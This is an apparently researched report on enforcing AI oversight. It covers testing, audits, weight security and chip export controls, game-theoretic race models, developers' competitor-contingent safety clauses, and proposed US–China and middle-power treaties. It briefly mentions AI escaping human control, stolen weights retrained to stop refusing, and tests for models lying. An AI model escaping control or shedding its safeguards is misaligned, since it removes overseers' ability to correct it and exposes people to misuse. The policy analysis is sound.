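# Coordination among powerful actors and the enforcement of AI oversight

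## What AI oversight infrastructure is and what it takes to enforce it

AI oversight infrastructure is the set of tests, reporting duties, audits, security measures and monitoring that let people observe and restrain advanced AI systems and their developers. Most of it is new. Some parts are legally binding, others depend on promises by companies, and few apply across national borders. Enforcing a rule means detecting violations and attaching consequences to them, so that actors who would rather break the rule follow it. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether successful enforcement requires all of the strongest states and companies, requires only a smaller group, or can be achieved by each government on its own.

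### The parts

Evaluators can test a model before its developer releases it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that they give the model questions or staged scenarios and check its responses for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, or bad behaviour, such as lying. In June 2026 President Trump asked American developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI has since submitted its Astra model, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but companies take part voluntarily and nobody has to publish the results. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government's framework tests hacking ability.

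Incident reporting catches some of what tests miss. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability, to report serious safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind the law, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims.

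*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. Few developers undergo audits this thorough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared twelve developers' published safety policies and found firm commitments to third-party compliance reviews at Anthropic and at G42, an Emirati company. Others promised audits at their own discretion or limited them to security.

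Once a model is in use, its developer can monitor what customers do with it. According to CBS News, Anthropic reported that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use its Claude models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Misuse safeguards work earlier in the exchange, as when a model declines to help a member of the public break into a company's network.

All of this assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. A model's weights are its trained parameters. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, the weights of the largest open models, which anyone can download, take up only about one terabyte. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it where the developer can't monitor it and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Securing the weights therefore means cybersecurity, guarded buildings and vetted staff. *Domestic frontier AI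 regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) places weight security in the second phase of its plan for national regulation.

Chip tracking is a way to oversee AI hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, now requires foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can show roughly where each one is.

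Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which prevents failures before or while a system operates, from oversight in a narrower sense, which mostly detects failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid future ones. They class a model's refusals as control and incident reports as oversight. They add that oversight can prevent harm only when some form of control backs it. For example, finding a flaw in testing before release prevents no harm unless someone fixes it.

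### Four links

Enforcement has the same built-in dependence. A rule holds against an unwilling actor only if it forbids the conduct that matters, it covers everyone able to break it, breaches are detected, and the response makes a breach not worthwhile.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sets a strict condition for coverage, that a control regime must cover capacity wherever there is enough of it to violate an agreement. Detection depends on verification, which means checking whether a party is keeping a rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) regards verification as essential to timely enforcement, though verification is separate from punishment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a detected hazard may go unaddressed if no one has usable authority to intervene.

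American controls on AI chips show what happens when each of these links is weak. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but for years the rule governed where a seller shipped a chip and largely ignored who used it. An investor explained in The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* that a data centre in Malaysia could lawfully buy Nvidia processors and let a customer in Shenzhen log in to them.

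Licensing coverage was also incomplete. Companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence until November 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The Biden administration had issued a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025. In May 2025, days before it was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the requirement.

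Outright smuggling has tested regulators' ability to detect violations of export controls on AI chips. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to a user, and it can be diverted at each sale. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, has very few resources for tracing smuggled chips, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out.

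Enforcement also depends on how quickly the government responds to suspected violations. The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in 2024 and inspected a site with Singaporean officials in June 2025, according to the timeline in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. The government did not put the company on its trade blacklist until November 2026, about seventeen months after the inspection.

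Nobody has shown publicly that Megaspeed broke the law, and the company says it complied. Internal documents record contracts worth $13.3 billion for restricted Nvidia hardware, but Mint's *Inside Megaspeed's $13.3 billion AI deals* stresses that they neither identify the final users nor prove that any hardware reached China. Part of the uncertainty comes from the rule itself, because while renting computing power to Chinese customers remained legal, finding such rentals did not establish a violation.

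Washington is now fixing weaknesses in its chip export controls piecemeal. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule, in effect since November 19, 2026, that requires sellers to get a licence to supply data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of remote computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Chip Security Act, which would require checks on the location of exported chips, is being added to a defence bill that Congress has yet to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Better location data would have done little about Megaspeed, though, because the department already had suspicions two years before the company was blacklisted.

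### Who could defeat a rule

Few actors can develop frontier AI, mainly because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised processors, according to Barnett. If thousands of actors could do it, holding the four links together would be hopeless. The United States and China are the main actors in AI development and the dominant geopolitical powers, so Barnett thinks each could plausibly bring its allies into an agreement.

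There are few major AI developers. Executives of five of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI) and of the chip designer Nvidia signed a set of voluntary safety pledges that the White House presented in September 2026. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

The chip supply chain, which Koopmanschap and Barten describe, is narrower still. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. That memory, a very fast kind called high-bandwidth memory, comes from only three firms: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Each of these stages is a chokepoint, meaning a product or service that few actors control and others cannot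 easily do without. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track new AI chips from the factory onward and, in the worst case, halt production.

None of the five companies is Chinese, and only Micron is American. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore still need the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to cooperate, willingly or under pressure.

It is uncertain how long the group will stay small. China is building its own AI chips, with Huawei in the lead. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year in the estimates that Barnett collects. At those rates, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years at the slow end and fewer than 30 at the fast end. Once trained, a model can run on a single cluster of a few processors, so far more people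 can already misuse a stolen model than can build one.

### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that all the most powerful actors must coordinate, because any one of them could defeat a rule by staying outside it. Barnett takes this view of restraint on AI development, arguing that a catastrophically dangerous system would threaten everyone wherever it was built, and that states will hold back for long only if they are confident that their rivals are doing the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. The council would have few other members so that it could act quickly.

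Repeated historical cases of capable outsiders undoing regimes would support this version. So would governments dropping safety rules and citing a rival as the reason. There are early signs of the latter. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that both American and Chinese lawmakers appeared to be retreating from more ambitious proposals so as not to fall behind. A regime that worked for decades with a major power outside it would be strong evidence against this version.

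A more modest version requires only a minimum coalition, the smallest set of actors whose joint action makes the rule effective. This version depends on the coalition's leverage over states that have not joined. It gains support if those states change their conduct because the coalition controls a market or a component they need, and loses support if they build substitutes or if coalition members quietly keep selling to them. The evidence from chip controls is mixed. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times observed that Chinese vendors still train their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips, which suggests both that the vendors depend on those chips and that the controls leak.

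The remaining version is that each government can enforce oversight alone. A government may regulate only the developers within its own reach, as California does. Singer and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, so a rule made alone can spread by imitation. A government may also impose its rules on companies abroad, as the United States does with chips, but this requires control of a chokepoint, which most governments lack. If developers kept to strict rules at home while foreign competitors faced none, that would be evidence that a government can enforce oversight alone. Evidence against it would include developers moving away, governments giving in to competitive pressure, or serious harm from a model built outside the regulator's reach.

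Signatures do little to settle any of these disputes, because governments readily join agreements that don't require them to give anything up. Cases where someone had both the motive and the means to break a rule are more informative.

### A pause and lesser forms of coordination

The answer may also differ from rule to rule. A pause is the most demanding rule. The regime Barnett examines would prohibit training runs that use more than a set amount of computation, gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. A state that did this alone would give up its next models while its rival kept developing its own, so each side would need to be nearly certain that the other was complying.

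Tests, reporting and security burden developers much less. A developer that opens a model to government testers 30 days before release delays its launch by a month at most. One that guards its weights against theft protects its own investment, whatever its competitors do. Incident reports are useful even when only one side sends them.

Washington and Beijing have so far kept to these less demanding measures. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November Trump announced "joint guardrails" without saying what they were or how they would apply (WGCU 2026, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*). Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump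 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), so the rule has no announced means of detecting violations or responding to them.

Regulating AI takes less infrastructure than halting it, but the difference shrinks once a government wants proof of what happened in another country's laboratories. Baker and colleagues consider a rule under which developers could deploy powerful models widely only after evaluators had judged the risks manageable. To check compliance, inspectors would have to establish which models, data and code a data centre had used, which is much the same problem as checking a limit on training. Barnett likewise judges that steering or slowing AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. He thinks regimes based on legal liability, or on companies reporting the results of their own safety frameworks, need less infrastructure, but they give governments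 less assurance and therefore less safety.

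## Why competitors may drop oversight when each acts alone

When a developer holds a model back for more testing, it alone bears the losses from the delay, but everyone, including its competitors, benefits if the testing prevents an accident. This is the main reason to expect developers or states acting separately to end up with less oversight than they would all like. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps determine when that expectation is right.

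### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to keep or drop a costly form of oversight. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both drop it, the race between them becomes more dangerous and each gets 1. If only one drops it, that developer pulls ahead and gets 4, while the other gets 0.

| | B keeps oversight | B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps oversight** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
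| **A drops oversight** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the same numbers for two powers deciding whether to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution against reading much into the numbers beyond their ranking, and the same caution applies to the thresholds below.

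If the developers meet only once, A does better by dropping oversight whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps oversight, and 1 instead of 0 if B drops it. B faces the same choice, so both drop it and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both kept it. This is the prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither developer is reckless. Promising beforehand to keep oversight doesn't help, because each developer does better by breaking the promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

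Real developers interact repeatedly, so one that drops oversight today can lose its rival's cooperation later. How much that loss matters to it now depends on its discount factor, d, the value of a payoff in the next round as a fraction of the same payoff now. It is low for a developer that is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Suppose each developer keeps oversight until it catches the other cheating, after which both drop it for good. The threat to drop oversight is believable because doing so is the best reply to a rival that has already dropped it.

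If it takes k rounds to catch a cheat, the cheat gets 4 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round afterwards. An honest developer gets 3 throughout. Weighting each round by the discount factor, honesty pays if

3 ≥ 4(1 − d^k) + d^k, which simplifies to d^k ≥ 1/3.

If cheating is discovered after one round, d needs to be only 0.33, so even quite impatient developers would cooperate. The minimum rises to 0.69 if discovery takes three rounds and 0.83 if it takes six. Slower detection gives the cheater more rounds of extra profit and delays the penalty, so the penalty counts for less.

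The value of k depends on when the consequences arrive. If a round is a month, a delay of about seventeen months, like the one between Megaspeed's inspection and its blacklisting, would require a d of 0.94 for cooperation to hold. Even perfectly patient developers may fall short, because d can't exceed 0.8 if there is a one-in-five chance each month that the race ends for good. Cooperation would then fail if discovery took more than four months.

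Fast detection may not be enough to sustain cooperation if the cheat's advantage lasts. Suppose a head start lets the cheat keep earning w, greater than 1, in every round after discovery. The condition for cooperation becomes d^k ≥ 1/(4 − w). With w at 2 and a three-round delay, d must be at least 0.79 instead of 0.69. With w at 3, no developer that discounts the future at all will cooperate, however quickly its rival reacts, because it earns as much after discovery as it would have by cooperating. The only remedy then is to stop the cheating before it produces a lead.

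Dasdan (2025) argues in the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* that repeated interaction sustains cooperation only if the players are patient, the game never ends and everyone can observe everyone else's actions perfectly. AI development, Dasdan argues, does not meet these conditions. Dasdan points to the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on governing such weapons.

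The conditions are stricter than they need to be. With d at 0.9, the two developers above would cooperate even if discovery took ten rounds. Two countries at war have little cooperation left to lose, so they are a poor guide to rivals that still trade with each other. But Dasdan's worry about the game ending is harder to answer, because many people in AI expect that kind of decisive finish.

### When the parties need assurance

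The result changes if a developer that drops oversight alone gets 2 instead of 4. When its rival keeps oversight, a developer now gets 3 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it, so it has no reason to drop it. When its rival drops oversight, the developer still gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by dropping it. It is therefore stable for both developers to keep oversight or for both to drop it, and each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

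If p is the probability that the rival keeps oversight, keeping oversight is worth 3p on average and dropping it is worth 2p + (1 − p), so keeping it is better when p is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Threatening punishment achieves little here, because neither developer wants to cheat a partner who is cooperating. The developers need good evidence of each other's conduct, and it is in their interest to provide it.

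Customers could turn the dilemma into an assurance game. A bank that distrusts one developer's security can switch only if a competitor is more careful, so a developer loses business mainly when it drops oversight alone. Liability and accidents, by contrast, cost a careless developer money even when its rival is just as careless. If these losses exceed 1 in the original game, keeping oversight is the best choice whatever the rival does, and the developers don't need to coordinate.

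Liability and the risk of accidents may not be enough to deter competitors from dropping oversight. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so liability is the weakest deterrent for the biggest catastrophes. Fear of accidents doesn't always slow people down either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) notes that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, as the US military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets.

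Different kinds of AI oversight probably resemble different games. Guarding model weights may benefit a developer regardless of what others do. Government testing before release is closer to an assurance game, since a developer that refused it while competitors accepted could put customers off. A long pause in training is the most plausible case of a prisoner's dilemma, and a severe one, because a developer that trained through the pause might gain a lasting lead. Beliefs matter as well as actual payoffs, because two governments that each think they can win by cheating will race even if both are wrong.

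### Models of AI races

The game so far leaves out partial oversight and any lead one actor has over another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that includes both. Each of n teams has a capability, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins the race to build the first powerful AI.

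The winning team's safety level is the probability that it succeeds. If it fails, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it succeeds, it gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. If they know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its margin over the runner-up divided by e. A leader with a rival just behind it therefore takes almost no precautions, while one whose margin is at least e is completely safe without any agreement.

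The race tends to become more dangerous as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. In the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams, e at 1 and μ at 2, the risk of disaster is zero when no team knows any capability, even its own, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when all capabilities are public. With five teams, the figures rise to 60, 67 and 67 percent. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When all capabilities are public, even strong teams take big risks whenever the race is close.

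Making capabilities public can also lower the risk. If two teams are only mildly hostile and cutting corners counts for a lot compared with skill (both e and μ at 0.5), the risk is 78 percent when capabilities are private and 67 percent when they are public.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that the result also depends on assuming that the highest score always wins. When they added luck and varied how decisive a small lead was, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads usually settled the race. In their main example, this requires that a lead of 0.1, on a capability scale from 0 to 1.44, give more than about a 65 percent chance of winning.

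Competitors may also rush when they don't know a rival's strength. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the US Air Force came to believe in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and could have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4.

The discussion above concerns knowledge of what a rival can do, but the repeated game depended on knowing whether the rival is keeping the rule. Published test results reveal both. An inspector could instead confirm that a laboratory ran the required tests without revealing how well its model performed. This would shorten the time it takes to catch a cheat and tell competitors little about how close the race is.

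Stafford and colleagues instead dropped the assumption that the race is over in a single move. In their model, two states learn about a technology over many rounds. In each round, a state can wait, use a version it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build, which is also the most dangerous. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, and both states get −1 in a disaster. Since e is less than 1, losing is always better than a disaster.

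In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a close race can be safer than a lopsided one. The main result is that a trailing state will gamble on a technology it barely understands if it is very hostile to the leader and capable enough to have a real chance. It becomes more careful once it catches up, because it can then compete with a version it understands better. A moderately hostile or weak trailing state instead holds back until it catches up, which makes the close race more dangerous, as in the simpler model.

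This limits how far a leader can rely on its lead. If a rival is desperate and capable, the leader may deploy early to end the race before the rival causes a disaster. Caution is easiest for the leader when its rivals are too far behind for a gamble to be worthwhile.

Openness has mixed effects for the same reason. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it could bring two hostile states level and make both more willing to wait, but could also turn a weak competitor into a capable one. A state that expects its secrets to leak also has a reason to use its lead before losing it.

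Even safety research can backfire in the model. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states can hold back from using their most powerful version while one is behind, if using it carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. Below about 17 percent, they always use it. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would lead both states to deploy something that is still very dangerous. Further improvements would reduce the overall risk.

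In all these models, enmity between competitors never reduces the risk of disaster and often increases it. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but several AI developers release powerful models every year, so the risk from AI is probably worse than the basic models suggest. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed the loser's tests to cause harm too, both sides became less careful, because each gained less protection from its own caution. The percentages are not forecasts, because the modellers chose the inputs, but they help identify what to find out about a real race, such as how hostile the competitors are and whether a small lead would settle it.

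### Whether racing pays

A race makes sense only if winning is worth the danger, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it isn't, even for a state that cares only about itself. In their version of the usual case for racing, each side gets a payoff of 2 if both race. They lower this to 1 because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including AI that escapes human control, misuse by whoever controls it, and a preventive war by the side that fears losing.

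Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the claim, often made by supporters of racing, that technical research will make AI safe. They argue that even AI that does exactly what its users intend could be misused or start a war, and that laws and institutions adapt slowly. Racing also hurts the research, because if AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it.

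Lowering the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1 also makes cooperation easier to sustain in the repeated game. Each side has more to lose from a breakdown, so the requirement for cooperation falls from d^k ≥ 1/2 to d^k ≥ 1/3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would gain as much as people hope or fear. They think a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else, may require a very large lead. Competitors could prevent such a lead by stealing the leader's model weights or sabotaging its data centres, and an AI that improves itself very quickly might escape the control of the state that built it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3.

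That change has less effect than they suggest. Racing alone now gives a state the same payoff as mutual restraint, 3, but a state whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back therefore has a higher expected payoff from racing. The game would become an assurance game only if the payoff for racing alone were below 3.

Their case has to rest on their other arguments. They note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, although they leave this out of their numbers. If a race between both sides is worse than losing, holding back is the better choice even against a rival that races. They also argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that starts racing makes others more likely to race. They think threats to sabotage an opponent's most advanced projects might deter it for a while but could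 lead to a nuclear crisis.

Whether the rival is already racing is partly a factual question. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged that there was no race to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open-weight. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still find that China doesn't appear determined to race to superintelligence, although President Trump describes AI as a contest to win. If they are right, an American sprint could lead China to start racing, which is what Washington fears.

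### Clauses about competitors in company policies

AI companies have begun to make their safety commitments depend on what their rivals do. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators.

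The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits Anthropic to delays for safety in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

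If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will act like the cautious leader in the race models. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has catastrophic risk under control, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match or exceed their protections, as a player in an assurance game does when it trusts the others. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

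Neither promise to delay applies when the evidence is unclear, or in a close race with one careless competitor, which is among the most dangerous situations in the models. In the assurance game above, a developer needed only better-than-even odds that its rival would cooperate, whereas Anthropic requires strong evidence about all of its relevant competitors. The company also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement.

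Anthropic says the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". The company weakened its promise because of what it expected competitors to do. This fits the prisoner's dilemma but is weak evidence for it, since a company that simply wanted to move faster could give the same explanation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by any AI company worthless. That loss of trust itself makes restraint less likely in an assurance game, where each developer's restraint depends on what it expects from the others.

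OpenAI's clause does the opposite, allowing it to do less if a rival does less. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause is part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

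The test of overall risk may not hold OpenAI back much. Once one company has released a dangerous system, another can argue that a second adds little risk, and a third can then say the same. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar ratchet, in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others. The promise of a public acknowledgement is more useful, because competitors and governments would not have to discover the change themselves.

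## Which states an enforcing coalition would need

A company that ties its restraint to its competitors' conduct can do little to change that conduct, but a group of governments can if it is willing to take on the burden of enforcement and strong enough to make it work. How large the group must be depends on which states gain enough from a rule to accept that burden, and on how much damage a single outsider can do.

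### Theories of coalition size

States that enforce oversight spend money and lose goodwill, while the safety they produce benefits even states that contribute nothing. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups therefore tend to supply too little of such shared benefits. The exception is a group in which one member gains so much that it would rather pay the whole cost itself than go without.

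Suppose that enforcing a rule costs 12. A state that gains 15 from the rule will enforce it alone. If the two largest states gain 8 each and a hundred smaller ones gain 0.1 each, neither large state will act alone, but together they gain 16 and can share the cost. The hundred small states gain only 10 in total, so they would lose by enforcing the rule without the large ones.

The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a stable international order does not need a hegemon, a single dominant state that maintains the order for everyone. Many scholars of international relations had thought one was necessary. While a dominant state does this work, the next-largest states can leave it to that state. Once the dominant state weakens, they have a reason to share the work, and because there are few of them, each can see whether the others are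 contributing.

Daniel Drezner argued in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that global regulation works if and only if the great powers agree on it. He defined great powers by the size of their domestic markets, which at the time meant the United States and the European Union. If they agree, they can write the rules in a small club and press everyone else to follow; otherwise, rival standards compete. Applied to AI, this definition would include the European Union, which has few frontier developers, and leave out Taiwan, which makes most AI chips.

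Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) adds that some shared benefits need far more participants than others. One capable state could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Slowing climate change depends on the total effort of all countries. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest country, because the disease could spread again from anywhere it remained. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

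The parts of AI oversight differ in the same way. Research on testing methods needs only a single best effort, since every government can use a good test once someone has published it. Incident reporting depends on total effort, because each report adds information. The security of model weights depends on the weakest member, because a thief needs only one copy and will look for it at the least careful developer with a powerful enough model.

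Testing models before release helps even if only some states require it, because each tested model removes some risk, but a single untested open-weight model could be enough to enable the worst kinds of misuse. Partial participation in chip controls also helps, because it reduces the total number of chips that get through, but one major supplier that sold freely could undo everyone else's work.

A pause in training works only if every state able to train a frontier model complies, though a state that kept training might need time to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives rough estimates of that time. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.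 If China paused too but nobody restrained other countries, the next competitor might take a couple of years. Eradicating smallpox was easier in one respect, because no country wanted to keep the disease, whereas a state that trains through a pause may expect to profit.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

MIRI's November 2025 draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues argue that the halt must eventually cover every country, and expect the United States and China together to have enough influence to bring in nearly all the others.

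The two would be the first members of the executive council and would pay for the regular budget along with any later members, much as Olson's theory predicts. The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. Amendments bind every party once the council agrees to them. Other countries can recommend changes and may be invited to the council's debates, but cannot vote.

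Members would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in declared and monitored facilities.

Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limits on chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate they cite, the 16-chip limit would have to drop below one chip within three years to give the same protection. They count roughly 5,000 researchers at the leading AI companies, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, so even a few could seriously damage the agreement by moving to a country outside it.

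Countries that join would get security and continued access to AI chips for permitted uses, while the coalition would deny countries that don't join both the chips and the machines that make them. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities, which are open to international inspections even though Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

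A country accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council could then order closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could use force to stop any state, member or not, from building superintelligence, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Before leaving, a state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

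These penalties would work better against small states than against the two on the council, the United States and China. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both governments all of the technical body's information for their own investigations, and by letting any party act on credible evidence without waiting for a vote. So between the two superpowers, the agreement would depend on each side's fear of what the other might do if it caught a violation.

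The most serious objection is that neither government wants such a deal, which Scher and colleagues concede. They also acknowledge that the deal would give up America's lead in AI and might expose sensitive information. They reply that leaders who understood that the risk of extinction was even 10 percent would accept these drawbacks, and that governments could begin with much smaller steps, such as joint declarations, hotlines and advance notice of large training runs.

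The early stages of cooperation between the United States and China are plausible. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues that self-interest may be enough to bring them about, since both governments appear to be exploring ways to keep the most powerful models away from malicious users. But neither side has to give up its position in the race to pursue that goal, so agreement on it would reveal little about whether either would accept a halt.

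### Middle powers first

Other countries might not be willing to wait for the United States and China. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that both superpowers have put national advantage ahead of safety, which leaves the job of building international safety frameworks to middle powers such as Canada, Australia and countries in Europe and parts of Asia.

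One detailed proposal for a middle-power treaty has the same aim as MIRI's draft and could use the same verification system, but it doesn't assume that either superpower will cooperate at the start. Its supporters reason that middle powers can't win a race to superintelligence. Without a treaty, the best they can do is ally with a superpower and hope that it keeps control of its AI and respects their independence afterwards. Middle powers therefore have a strong interest in stopping everyone, including their allies, from building superintelligence.

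The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. Members would have no obligations until then, so no country would have to confront a superpower alone. After that, they would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member pursued more dangerous research, all members would increase the penalties together, from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation, at thresholds set in advance. In extreme cases, they would claim a right of self-defence.

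Supporters hope that a growing membership would eventually make the superpowers' rivalry work in the treaty's favor. Either superpower could then badly weaken the other by joining, and the one left outside would face the rest of the world alone.

The population requirement is harder to meet than the economic one. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce more than a quarter of the world's GDP but have less than a tenth of its people. The treaty would therefore need India or many other populous countries, which may care more about access to AI than about superintelligence.

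Neither requirement measures control over AI. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have a small share of the world's economy and population, yet together they could stop the supply of new advanced chips. A much larger coalition without them could do little more than close its markets. If the aim is to put pressure on the superpowers, requiring particular chokepoint countries to be members would make more sense than counting GDP.

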